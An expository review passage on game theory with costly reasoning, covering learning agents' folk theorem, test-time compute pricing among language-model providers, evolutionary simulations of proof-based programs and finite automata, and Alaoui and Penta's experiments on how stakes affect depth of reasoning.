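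Their folk theorem covers two such agents that play a game against each other repeatedly. Play can come arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the long run, each player averages at least this guarantee if its hypotheses include the simplest fixed ones.

Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round and so has no reason to fear later punishment. An agent must test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than cooperation earns. The hypothesis fails if the other agent also tends to defect during the test rounds.

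The theorem doesn't determine who wins the demand game. A player can guarantee itself only 0 there, so the agents may end up with payoffs near 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 9. In matching pennies, a player who always shows the same side could lose every time, so the theorem even allows one agent to lose almost every round.

### Providers who choose how much to compute

A player can also compute too much because someone else pays for it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models companies that sell access to language models. Each company chooses its language model's test-time compute, the amount of computation the model does while producing an answer. More compute usually improves answers, but users pay for all of it, and the company earns a margin on every unit.

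If users always choose the company that offers them the most value after the price, the one capable of offering the most serves everyone. It is also the one that overspends. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that in equilibrium it uses as much compute as it can while still offering more than the best any rival could offer. In their introductory example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user, and prices are 25% above cost. The leading company has two modes:

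| Mode | Accuracy | Cost | User's gain | Company's profit | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low compute** | 70% | $0.25 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| **High compute** | 90% | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The rival can offer the user a gain of at most $0.38, so the leading company can choose high compute and still keep the user. It gains $0.19 by doing so, while the user loses $0.54. If the rival could offer $0.60, the leading company would have to return to low compute to keep the user.

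Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets, using measured accuracy and typical prices. With nine small models answering school mathematics problems, the joint gain in equilibrium was 16% below the gain from the best choice of compute levels. With three models that reason at length before answering, it was only about 0.6% below. These figures depend on the assumed value of a correct answer and on a fixed 25% profit margin.

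The proposed remedy is an auction in which companies bid a quality and a price. The winner receives what its answers are worth to the user, minus the net value the runner-up offered. Extra compute then raises the winner's profit only if it adds more to the value of the answers than to their cost. In the two simulated markets, the auction raised the joint gain by 25% and 4%.

### An asset or just ignorance?

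In the demand game, Ann gains from being unable to respond to Bob only because he responds to her. Suppose a fraction *h* of her opponents predict her demand and best-respond to it, and the rest always write 5. Writing 5 earns her 5 against either kind, while writing 9 earns her 9*h* on average, so writing 9 is better only if *h* is greater than 5/9. If all players write 9, they all get nothing.

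She also needs a choice that she would be happy for Bob to foresee. Matching pennies has no such choice, because Bob can beat either heads or tails if he sees it coming. In the demand game and in chicken, both players do badly if neither gives way, so when one player can't adjust, the other has reason to yield.

Weakness is useful only if the opponent knows about it. If Bob wrongly believes that Ann can factor the number, he may leave the work to her, and both lose 10. If he wrongly believes that she can't, he does the work himself, and she gets 3 even though she can factor it. Seeman uses this advantage to explain why people sometimes pretend to be less able than they are. But if capable players can profit by pretending, their opponents have reason to doubt that a player who seems weak really is.

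## Simulated populations: which strategies survive when complexity is charged

Evolutionary models can show whether players who start away from an equilibrium will reach it, and whether players already there will return after a small disturbance. A proof that the equilibrium exists doesn't establish either. The models follow a large population over time. Its members meet in pairs at random, and strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation.

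The standard model of this kind is the replicator dynamics. If a share *x*ᵢ of the population uses strategy *i*, which earns *u*ᵢ on average, and the whole population averages *ū*, that share changes at the rate

*x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*).

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, and a strategy that nobody uses never appears. Only a Nash equilibrium can be stable, because in any other state some better strategy would spread once a few players used it. But not every Nash equilibrium is stable, as Schlag (1993) notes in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*.

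### A cycle among four programs

Garrabrant simulated a population of the four programs and deducted ε from a program's payoff for each layer of proof it used. FairBot uses one layer and PrudentBot uses two. At each step, every type grew by a small amount proportional to its numbers times its expected payoff, which amounts to the replicator dynamics.

General defection is stable in this model, because a few FairBots among DefectBots rarely meet each other and so gain too little from cooperation to offset the penalty for their complexity. The equilibrium that mixes DefectBots with a share ε of FairBots is unstable, since each extra FairBot raises the payoff of the others. The good equilibrium, in which everyone's payoff is 2 − ε, is also unstable. Garrabrant found in simulation, but did not prove, that after a small disturbance the population slowly spirals away from it.

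The payoffs explain the spiral. Let *c*, *d*, *f* and *p* be the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. Then

- CooperateBots outgrow FairBots when *d* + 2*p* < ε,
- PrudentBots outgrow FairBots when *c* > ε,
- DefectBots outgrow FairBots when 2*c* + *d* > 1 − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and nearly everyone is a FairBot. CooperateBots earn 2 while FairBots earn 1.9, so CooperateBots slowly spread. Once they pass 10%, PrudentBots exploit enough of them to outgrow the FairBots. Once PrudentBots pass 5%, CooperateBots lose more to them than they save by not checking, so they decline relative to FairBots. When CooperateBots drop below 10% again, PrudentBots gain less from their second layer of proof than they are charged for it, so FairBots replace them and the cycle restarts. Predator and prey populations cycle in a similar way, with PrudentBots, like predators, peaking after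 the CooperateBots they exploit.

DefectBots also profit from CooperateBots, but they outgrow FairBots only while CooperateBots make up at least about 45% of the population. Even then, PrudentBots outgrow DefectBots as long as FairBots and PrudentBots together exceed 20%.

Solving the equations near the good equilibrium confirms that the spiral runs outward. Each turn is about 19% wider than the last when ε is 0.1, and 1.6% wider when it is 0.01. In Garrabrant's runs with a small ε, almost every starting mix of all four types ended up in a large cycle. FairBots made up almost the entire population most of the time, because CooperateBots have only a slight advantage over them and so spread slowly. DefectBots shrank to a very small share.

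As the charge for complexity falls, fewer starting populations end in general defection. In a population of only DefectBots and FairBots, for example, the FairBots take over when their share exceeds the charge, ε. That threshold is 10% at a charge of 0.1 and 1% at a charge of 0.01.

In Garrabrant's second model, the population starts with a few programs of each type. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each permanently becomes whichever type earns the most against the existing population. Unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots, the best choice for newcomers shifted among FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot, and none became a DefectBot.

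Garrabrant reported these runs informally and did not list the complexity charges or starting mixes. The first model also lets a type become extremely rare without dying out, which matters because the cycles keep growing. Once they are large, each lasts more than twice as long as the one before. In a finite population, PrudentBots could die out while rare. CooperateBots would then replace FairBots, any surviving DefectBots would replace CooperateBots, and a few FairBots could not reverse this. Cooperation would last only if mutation or immigration kept bringing PrudentBots back.

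### Automata that pay for each state

*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) simulates finite populations of automata that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a charge *k* deducted from an automaton's payoff for each of its states. Mutual cooperation earns 3 a round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The simulations used charges of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. As the charge shrank, cooperation rose toward the level it reached with no charge, which was itself below full cooperation. In games that never end, a charge of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero.

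Van Veelen and Garcia explain much of this with three strategies. A population of constant defectors can give way to tit for tat, which can give way to constant cooperation, which then gives way to defection again. In a very long game, when two tit-for-tat players meet, each earns 2 more per round than a defector gets, but tit for tat's second state reduces its payoff by *k*. Tit for tat therefore outgrows constant defection once its share of the population exceeds *k*/2. When *k* is 0.01, this threshold is 0.5%, which is less than one player in a population of 100 but five players in a population of 1,000. Chance mutations are much less likely to start cooperation in the larger population, and larger populations did cooperate less in the simulations.

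A lower charge makes cooperation easier to start and slower to break down. In a cooperative population, constant cooperators earn the same payoffs from the game as tit for tat, and they save *k*. When *k* is smaller, they spread more slowly, and it takes longer before defectors can exploit them.

If the game is likely to end sooner, tit for tat's loss in the first round matters more. With an 85% chance of another round, it must make up about 9% of the population to outgrow constant defection, even when the charge per state is close to zero. But the population can also leave defection in two steps. A program that defects first and then copies its opponent behaves like a constant defector when it plays against one, so if the charge for its extra state is close to zero, it can become common by chance. A player who always cooperates then gets 0 from it in the first round and 3 in every later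 round, which is much more than a constant defector gets. A higher charge makes the program less likely to become common.

In the version of this work that van Veelen and García published in 2019, average cooperation ranges from none to the level reached without charges, depending on the charge and the population size. In the simulations in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information*, a penalty on size broke down cooperation, but the simulations ran for only 100 generations, which van Veelen and García consider too short to support strong conclusions.

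Cooperation need not decline gradually as the charge rises. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) models conditional cooperators who punish defectors and pay *d* for following their more complex rules. Their stable share in a population that also contains defectors is

[*A* + √(*A*² − 4*B*(γ + *d*))] / 2*B*,

where *A*, *B* and γ depend on the other payoffs. This share falls as *d* rises, but it is still *A*/2*B* when the expression under the root reaches zero. If *d* rises any further, no stable mixture remains and the defectors take over.

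### One small cost, opposite conclusions

In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1991) reached a much more favourable conclusion about cooperation. They asked which automata could resist invasion by a few mutants. Their modified definition of evolutionary stability compares the existing automaton with a mutant first by how well each does against the existing one, then by how well each does against the mutant, and only then by their number of states.

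Suppose tit for tat enters a population of constant defectors in an endless game. Both strategies average 1 against defectors, since a loss in a single round doesn't affect the average. Against tit for tat, another tit-for-tat player averages 3 and a defector averages 1. Tit for tat does better here, so its extra state doesn't matter. Binmore and Samuelson prove that only populations with the highest possible joint payoff can be stable by their definition, so players in a stable population must eventually cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. One stable population consists of tat for tit, which defects in the first round and then cooperates with its copies.

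*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) shows that the conclusion reverses under the standard definition of evolutionary stability. If the cost of states is part of the payoff, a mutant's extra state counts against it before its success against other mutants is considered, because almost everyone it meets is a defector. Constant defection is then the only stable strategy. Volij also studies a learning process in which players sample some of the others' recent choices and choose a best reply from automata up to a fixed size. With probability one, everyone ends up defecting, whatever the starting mix.

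Both definitions treat the charge as tiny, but they differ on whether it outweighs the gains mutants make from meeting each other. Binmore and Samuelson assume the gains are larger, which is true when mutants exceed the threshold of *k*/2. Volij assumes the charge is larger, which is true when mutants fall short of that threshold. Van Veelen and Garcia accordingly find that Binmore and Samuelson's definition better describes low charges and small populations, while Volij's better describes high charges and large populations.

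Schlag objects that Binmore and Samuelson do not derive their definition from any process of change. He applies the replicator dynamics to automata that discount future payoffs and lose some payoff for each state they have. In a population of tat for tit, a "toothless" version that never punishes defection has the same number of states and earns the same payoff as the original, so it can become common by chance. A third automaton can then invade by cooperating with the original and defecting against the toothless version. Van Veelen and Garcia show that other cooperative equilibria have the same weakness, and it also affects the longer passwords that Muhammad and Joseph study. As a result, a population that uses a single automaton can resist every small invasion only if that automaton always defects.

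Schlag finds that tat for tit can resist other small invasions if a few of the automata that exploit the toothless version are already present, because they keep that version rare. This resembles Garrabrant's cycle, in which PrudentBots keep CooperateBots in check. As the complexity penalty approaches zero and players become more patient, tat for tit keeps this resistance, while constant defection becomes vulnerable to very small invasions.

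### Altruism, spite and rules of thumb

A complexity charge can help cooperation when players face several different games and would otherwise need a separate rule for each. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) study this possibility in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In their games, Ann and Bob choose efforts *a* and *b*, and Ann's payoff is

*a*(κ*b* + 1 − *a*).

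Bob's payoff has the same form. Each player's effort helps the other when κ is positive and harms the other when κ is negative.

A player either commits to a fixed effort or optimises. An optimiser tries to maximise its own payoff plus α times the other player's, so a positive α represents altruism and a negative α represents spite. Evolution acts only on the player's own payoff. Each player knows the other's strategy before choosing.

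Earlier work by Alex Possajennikov showed that when everyone optimises, evolution selects α = κ/(2 − κ). For two values of κ, this gives:

| Game | Preference | Effort | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **κ = 0.5** | Selfish, α = 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| **κ = 0.5** | Altruistic, α = 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| **κ = −0.5** | Selfish, α = 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| **κ = −0.5** | Spiteful, α = −1/5 | 0.417 | 0.156 |

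These preferences work as commitments. When effort is helpful, an altruist's greater effort leads the other player to work harder, which benefits the altruist. When effort is harmful, a spiteful player's greater effort makes the other player hold back. A spiteful player therefore gains against a selfish optimiser, but two spiteful players both do worse than two selfish ones.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even a tiny charge for optimising eliminates both altruistic and spiteful preferences when there is only one game. A player can avoid the charge by committing to the effort an optimiser would have chosen, much as CooperateBot avoids the charge that FairBot incurs. The only stable strategy is then the fixed effort from the selfish equilibrium. Both players are therefore worse off where altruism would have helped them, but better off where spite would have harmed them.

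With two games, a player who commits to a different effort in each incurs the per-rule charge twice. An optimiser uses the same α in both games, so it incurs that charge only once, plus a small charge for optimising. The simulations ran for 30 rounds with populations of 10 and an optimising charge of 0.00001. In each round, players usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy.

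In one experiment, players divided their time between a game with κ = 0.5 and one with κ = −0.5, and the per-rule charge varied from 0 to 0.002. With no charge, most populations settled on the selfish equilibrium of each game. At intermediate charges, populations often alternated between selfish optimisers and players who exploited those optimisers by committing to fixed efforts. A charge of 0.0015 was enough for optimisers to take over in every mix of the two games.

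The effect on joint payoffs depended on how often players faced the harmful game. When they faced it half the time or less, altruism evolved and joint payoffs were the highest at any charge. At 70%, preferences were almost selfish and joint payoffs barely changed. At 90%, spite evolved and joint payoffs were close to their lowest. The charge determined whether players used one general preference, and the mix of games made that preference altruistic or spiteful.

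A fairly rare game can have a large influence if its effects are strong. When DiGiovanni and colleagues combined a strongly harmful game (κ = −0.75) with a weakly helpful one (κ = 0.05), spite evolved even when the harmful game was uncommon, and grew little stronger once that game made up more than about 10% of play. In another experiment, where the second game had almost no effect on the other player, optimisers remained roughly selfish unless κ in the first game was above 0.1 or below −0.1.

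For these last two experiments, the researchers set the per-rule charge near the lowest value at which optimisers almost always won. The runs therefore show which preferences evolve when the charge is high enough for optimisers to win, but not how often it is that high. A per-rule charge of 0.0015 is 150 times the charge for optimising, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They reply that learning to optimise may take effort mostly once, whereas learning a separate rule for each situation, and recognising when to use it, takes continuing effort.

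Penalising complexity can also protect inefficient behaviour. In the "secret handshake" that Arthur Robson described in 1990, mutants imitate the existing population when they meet its members but cooperate with one another. Without a complexity penalty, such mutants can invade any inefficient population. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that recognising one's own kind requires a more complex strategy, so with a penalty, the mutants can't displace the fixed selfish effort in a single game. They expect a similar result with several games but have not proved it.

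### Choices made by the modeller

In most simulations of this kind, a mutant is equally likely to have any strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, instead made some mutations more likely than others, depending on the parent's strategy. Plausible mutation patterns of this type led to less cooperation than earlier studies had found, both in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players can punish those who don't contribute to a shared fund.

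The list of available strategies matters just as much. For example, adding a low-complexity program that recognises the others' exact code would change Garrabrant's cycle. Simulations can show a path that an equilibrium proof leaves out, such as the two-step escape from defection, but whether a real population could follow it depends on which strategies its members can invent or copy.

The models also lack a common unit of cost. A charge of 0.1 per state nearly eliminates cooperation among van Veelen and Garcia's automata in endless games, while the same charge per layer of proof leaves Garrabrant's good equilibrium in place, although it is unstable. Neither model includes a way to measure what a state or a layer of proof would cost a real player, so we can't tell from either model whether 0.1 is high or low.

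## Experiments on stakes: do people reason further when it pays more?

If thinking takes effort, people should reason further when more is at stake. In laboratory experiments in Barcelona and Cologne, larger rewards led people to choose as if they had reasoned, on average, between a tenth of a step and one and a half steps further. Some of that change may have involved no extra thought.

### Counting steps of reasoning

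In the guessing game, each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and names 33. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 names 22, and further steps of the same reasoning lead to 15, 10 and 7. In equilibrium, either everyone names 0 or everyone names 1.

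This is level-k reasoning. A player starts from a default action, here a random number, and replaces it *k* times, each time with the best reply to the previous action. Rosemarie Nagel and, separately, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced the idea in the mid-1990s to describe how people play games that are new to them.

When 128 students in Cologne played the guessing game once, in four groups, 38 named a number close to 33 (one step of reasoning), 12 a number close to 22 (two steps) and 11 a number close to 15 (three steps). Seven others named numbers that fit further steps, and two named 0, the equilibrium. The remaining 58 named numbers that fit no step of reasoning. The winning numbers ranged from 27 to 32, so players who stopped after one step came close to winning, while those who named the equilibrium lost.

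The first level-k models take each person's level as given, as a kind of computation limit. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) let the level depend on the stakes instead. In their model, each further step of reasoning about what the other player will think has a cost *c*(*k*) and a value *v*(*k*). The cost depends on the person and on how hard the game is to understand, and the value depends only on the payoffs. The player stops before the first step whose cost exceeds its value.

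The player looks only one step of reasoning ahead, because she doesn't know what she hasn't thought of yet. She may therefore stop just before a difficult step that would have made all the later ones easy.

A player who consciously weighed the effort of further reasoning against its value would also have to decide how long to think about that decision, and so on without end. *Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2013) avoids this regress by treating the stopping point as a result of the reasoning process rather than a conscious choice. In its model, people stop as if they had compared effort and value.

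### The 11–20 game

To test the model, Alaoui and Penta adapted a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets *x* extra tokens, and if they name the same number, both get 10 extra.

Someone who ignores the other player names 20, the largest amount on offer. If Ann expects Bob to name 20, her best reply is 19. If she expects 19, her best reply is 18, and so on down to 11. The chain ends at 11 because, if Bob names 11, Ann gets 21 by also naming 11 but only 20 by naming 20. In the original game, which had no bonus for a tie, the best reply to 11 was 20, so the chain started again and deeper reasoning could lead to a higher number.

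Naming 20 is also the safe option, since it pays at least 20 whatever Bob does. Each further step leads Ann to give up one more sure token for a chance at the bonus:

| Steps | Number named, and guaranteed | Payoff if the other took one step fewer, *x* = 20 | The same, *x* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| 2 | 18 | 38 | 98 |
| 3 | 17 | 37 | 97 |
| 9 | 11 | 31 | 91 |

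Raising *x* doesn't change the chain of best replies, so Alaoui and Penta assume that it changes the value of each step of reasoning but not the cost. They would not compare this game with higher-stakes chess, because chess is also harder to think about.

In one version of the model, the value of a step is the most Ann could gain by changing her current choice, over everything Bob might do:

*v*(*k*) = max [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*ₖ₋₁, *b*)],

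where *a*ₖ₋₁ is the number she has reached so far, and the maximum runs over all her numbers *a* and all of Bob's numbers *b*. When *x* is 20 and she is about to name 20, she could gain at most 18, by switching to 18 if Bob names 19. The first four steps are worth 18, 18, 21 and 22. When *x* is 80, each is worth 60 more.

Suppose these steps cost Ann the equivalent of 6, 12, 30 and 100 tokens. With the small bonus she takes two steps and names 18, because the third costs 30 and is worth only 21. With the large bonus she takes the third step too and names 17. If the third step had shown her that the pattern continues, so that every later step cost almost nothing, she would have named 11 with the large bonus.

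Whenever both players reason one step further, they lose two tokens between them. Two players who don't reason at all get 30 tokens each, while two who reach the equilibrium get 21 each, before subtracting anything for the effort of reasoning.

### Reasoning about how far the other will reason

The number Ann names also depends on how far she thinks Bob will reason. Suppose she can take *K*ₐ steps and believes that he takes *K*ᵦ. If she also believes that he judges her correctly, she plays at level

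min(*K*ₐ, *K*ᵦ + 1).

If Ann can take four steps of reasoning but expects Bob to take one, she plays at level 2 and names 18. Raising only her bonus doesn't change her choice, because she can already reason further than she needs to. Raising only Bob's bonus may lead her to expect a second step from him, in which case she names 17. If she instead thinks he reasons further than she can, she names 16, the lowest number she has an argument for, and only her own stakes affect her choice.

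Ann's choice can also depend on what she thinks Bob believes about her. Suppose she can take five steps and thinks he can take three. If she thinks he knows she can take five, she expects him to name 17, so she names 16. If she thinks he believes she can take only one, she expects him to name 18, so she names 17.

### The experiment in Barcelona

Alaoui and Penta recruited 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra. In three sessions, they separated students of mathematics, science and economics from students of humanities, human resources and translation. In the other three, they grouped students by their scores on a half-hour test, which included a code-breaking game and two problems that require working backwards from the end. They told students who scored above the median that they were "high" and the rest that they were "low".

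Each student then played the 11–20 game against someone from their own group and against someone from the other group. In a third treatment, a science student faced a number that a humanities student had chosen against another humanities student, and vice versa. This tested whether people consider what their opponent believes. Everyone played each treatment twice with a bonus of 20 and twice with a bonus of 80, without learning any results until the end. A token was worth five cents, and the researchers paid for one randomly chosen game in every six.

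The table shows the average number named. The first group combines the science students with those labelled "high", and the second combines the humanities students with those labelled "low".

| Group | Opponent | *x* = 20 | *x* = 80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science or "high"** | Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | −0.5 |
| | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | −0.6 |
| | Other group, playing among themselves | 18.0 | 16.9 | −1.1 |
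| **Humanities or "low"** | Own group | 16.9 | 15.6 | −1.3 |
| | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 | −1.2 |
| | Other group, playing among themselves | 16.9 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

All six changes are in the predicted direction and statistically significant. About 80% of the changes individuals made when the bonus changed also fit the theory.

Beliefs about the opponent had a smaller effect. With the small bonus, science and "high" students named higher numbers against the other group, as they should if they expected that group to reason less, but the difference was clear only in the third treatment. The other students chose much the same numbers against everyone. With the large bonus, the science and "high" students also chose nearly the same numbers against both groups. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the others to reason as far as themselves once enough was at stake. This is consistent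 with the model but does not follow from it.

The second group named lower numbers throughout, although people took the first group to be more sophisticated. A low number is therefore a poor measure of ability. It may reflect a belief that the opponent is clever, or just a careless choice. People who picked at random would average 15.5, almost exactly the second group's average with the large bonus. Not everyone in that group picked at random, since 17 and 18 were their most common choices, but more random play would also have lowered their average.

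Given how people played, 17 or 18 earned the most, depending on the treatment, and 11 earned the least in nearly every treatment. A student who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and played it would have earned less than one who stopped after two or three steps, even if thinking took no effort.

### Thinking harder or giving up a sure amount?

A larger bonus can lower the number Ann names even if she thinks no further. Suppose she expects Bob to name 19 with probability 45% and 18 with probability 55%. Including the bonus for a tie, naming 18 earns her 23.5 + 0.45*x* on average, and naming 17 earns her 17 + 0.55*x*. When *x* is 20, 18 earns more (32.5 against 28). When *x* is 80, 17 earns more (61 against 59.5). Her beliefs about Bob haven't changed, but the sure token she gives up matters less compared with the larger bonus. This can't happen in the simple version of the model, where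 each player is certain of the other's choice, but real players are rarely certain.

An experiment at the University of Cologne, with the same 128 students who played the guessing game, helps separate the two explanations. The players chose among ten boxes in a row. The rightmost box held 20 points, and a player earned a bonus of 20 or 40 points for choosing the box just to the left of the opponent's, but no bonus for a tie. In the stepped version, the amounts fell by 1 or 2 points a box from right to left. In the flat version, the other nine boxes all held the same amount, either 17 or 14 points.

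In the flat version, a player gives up points for the first step but not for later ones. If a player's beliefs about the opponent stay the same, doubling the bonus can't change which of the nine equal boxes is best; it can only make that box better than the sure 20.

Doubling the bonus raised the average number of steps from 1.51 to 1.71 in the stepped version and from 1.46 to 1.58 in the flat one. In a further analysis of the flat version, more people left the 20-point box, but there was no clear effect on the number of steps. The same pattern would appear if the larger bonus made people more willing to give up a sure amount but did not make them reason further. The test is not decisive, because over 60% of choices in the flat version were at level 0 or 1, which makes an effect on later steps hard to detect.

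Changing the sure amount had a surprisingly large effect. Cutting it from 17 to 14 in the nine boxes lowered the average by 0.49 steps, while doubling the bonus raised it by only 0.12. If the value of a step is the most a player could gain from it, the cut takes 3 points off the value of the first step and leaves the later ones unchanged, while doubling the bonus adds 20 points to the value of every step. Under the model, doubling the bonus should therefore have had the larger effect if costs are fixed and people play as far as they have reasoned. Caution about giving up sure points would explain the result more easily than a cost of thinking.

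### Timing the decisions

The Cologne researchers also recorded how long each decision took, as a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the choice itself. In both versions of the box game, the average choice took about ten seconds, and choices that required more steps took longer. This was also true among decisions by the same person, so the pattern wasn't only due to slow people choosing differently. The guessing game showed the same pattern, except among students who did poorly on a test with questions like the one about the bat and the ball. Some of these students may have picked a low number by chance.

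In the stepped version, people with the larger bonus went further but decided faster. If each step took a fixed time, the extra steps should have made them slower.

The model can accommodate this if people complete a step faster when more depends on it. Psychologists have known for over a century that people choose more quickly between options that differ more in value. Total thinking time is then

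*T* = τ₁(*v*(1)) + τ₂(*v*(2)) + … + τₖ(*v*(*k*)),

where each τ, the time for one step, falls as the value of that step rises. Someone who takes two steps of 4 seconds each with a small bonus needs 8 seconds. If a larger bonus leads her to take three steps of 2.5 seconds each, she needs only 7.5. At 3 seconds a step, she would need 9.

Under the model, a larger bonus can raise or lower total decision time, so neither result counts against it. In the flat version, for example, the larger bonus made decisions slower. The better test is whether each extra step adds less time when the bonus is larger. Each step did add less time in the stepped version, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The flat version showed no clear difference.

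Timing was more informative in a third version, which kept 20 points in the rightmost box but put the next-highest amount at the far left and the lowest amount next to the 20. The best replies were the same as before, so choosing one of the two leftmost boxes should have required eight or nine steps. Between 25% and 33% of players chose one of them, depending on the amounts and the bonus. Players who chose the 20 points decided quickly, but among the other choices, decision times didn't rise with the supposed number of steps. Those who chose the two leftmost boxes were probably taking the largest amount that still left them a chance of the bonus, although their choices alone would have looked like very deep reasoning.

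### One number for several games

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a set of games in which people played close to equilibrium until the experimenters changed one payoff. The change often left the standard prediction as it was, but behaviour shifted sharply. Alaoui and Penta apply their model to five of the games. One is a version of matching pennies:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
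|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays top** | *x*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Ann plays bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, Ann plays top half the time whatever *x* is, because *x* doesn't affect Bob's payoffs. But when *x* was 320, 96% of people in her role played top.

In the model, when *x* is 320, a player inclined to play bottom could gain up to 280 by switching, so she keeps thinking. Once she is inclined to play top, switching could gain her at most 40, so she is more likely to stop. The more sophisticated players in Bob's role foresee this and play right. The less sophisticated ones have no such imbalance in their own payoffs, so they split evenly between left and right.

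To get numerical predictions, Alaoui and Penta assume that costs rise with each step of reasoning, that starting points are evenly spread over the possible outcomes, and that players know how many of the others are less sophisticated. The only unknown left is the share of less sophisticated players. They set it at 32%, so the model predicts that 68% + 16% = 84% of people in Bob's role play Right when *x* is 320, which matches what Goeree and Holt observed. They keep the same share for the other cases.

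| *x* | Top, observed | Top, predicted | Right, observed | Right, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 96% | 83% | 84% | 84% (fitted) |
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| 44 | 2% | 0% | 20% | 16% |

With the same value of 32%, the model also predicts behavior fairly well in a game where two players try to coordinate on a good outcome and one of them has a safe option. Raising a payoff that the other player gets only if the safe option is used cut the share of pairs reaching the good outcome from 80% to 32%. The model predicts a fall from about 69% to 34%.

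A simpler account also explains what people did in Ann's role, so the close fit doesn't show that thinking has a cost. In this account, Ann assumes that Bob chooses at random and reasons one step from there, whatever the value of *x*. She always expects 60 from bottom. She expects 180 from top when *x* is 320, so she plays top, but only 42 when *x* is 44, so she plays bottom.

Varying depth of reasoning could explain more in the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 180 to 300, and both receive the lower one. If the numbers differ, whoever named the higher one also pays *x* to the other. Undercutting the opponent is profitable for any positive *x*, so the only equilibrium is 180. When *x* was 180, about 80% of people chose numbers close to 180, and when it was 5, about 80% chose numbers close to 300. If reasoning starts at 300, the first step could gain a player more than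 350 when *x* is 180, but less than 10 when it is 5. However, a player who always takes just one step, assuming that the opponent chooses at random, would also move from 290 to 180 as *x* rises.

In another of the five games, Goeree and Holt added 300 to every payoff. This leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged, so the model predicts the same choices. The players with four options hardly changed their behaviour. Among those with two options, the share choosing the more popular one rose from 68% to 84%, a rise the model can explain only as chance.

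### Reasoning that doesn't fit cost and value

Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, work out what must be true of a person's reasoning for the decision to stop to look like a comparison of cost and value. Alaoui and Penta (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, call these conditions weak and intuitive. The main ones, which Alaoui and Penta (2021) set out formally in a companion note of the same title, are roughly these:

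- If a person's choice makes no difference to the payoff, thinking about it has no value. Adding an amount that the person can't affect gives no new reason to think.
- The reward needed to make someone think about such a pointless choice is the same however much the choice pays. This reward measures the cost of the step.
- If some reward is enough to make a person think further, there is an exact amount at which they are indifferent.
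- A person who stops now values the problem at what their current choice would bring.
- People expect to make sensible use of what they work out.

The note also considers a person who looks further ahead than the next step. Suppose one step costs 3 and reveals nothing useful by itself, but makes possible a second step that also costs 3 and is sure to raise the payoff by 10. Someone who looks only one step ahead never starts, while someone who looks two steps ahead takes both and gains 4.

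Alaoui and Penta name two kinds of behaviour that don't seem to fit a cost-benefit account: choking under pressure, and aversion to thinking or overthinking. People choke when higher stakes make them perform worse. In the model, a higher value of reasoning never reduces the number of steps, so choking would require the stakes themselves to raise the cost. Aversion to thinking is harder to recognise, because a high cost also makes people avoid thought. The two can be told apart if someone would pay to lose the opportunity to think. A cost of thinking can't explain that, because the person could avoid the cost by not thinking.

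### What could count against the theory

A single game can't test the theory, because any number a person names is consistent with some set of reasoning costs. If Ann names 17, she may have found a fourth step of reasoning not worth the effort, or she may have expected Bob to name 18. Alaoui and Penta therefore test only how choices change between games that they assume are equally hard.

Some of these predictions hold whatever the costs are. Raising both players' bonuses in the 11–20 game should never lead anyone to name a higher number, and adding a constant to every payoff should change nothing. Raising only one player's bonus gives a sharper test. If Ann believes that Bob reasons less far than she does, the number she names should change with his bonus but not with her own. If a larger bonus just makes her more willing to give up sure tokens, her number should change with her own bonus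 instead. Experimenters can also keep the rewards fixed and make thinking harder, for instance with time pressure.

All these tests rely on a rule for deciding which games are equally hard. Alaoui and Penta count two games as equally hard if players have the same actions and follow the same path of reasoning in both, and in practice they infer the path from the best replies. The third box game had the same best replies as the stepped version, but many players seem to have ignored them once a different box drew their attention. A researcher can then conclude that the two games were not equally hard, but in that case the theory makes no prediction about the comparison. To keep the theory testable, researchers have to decide which games to compare before they see how people play them.

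## Experiments on thinking time: what players do when reasoning is made harder or easier

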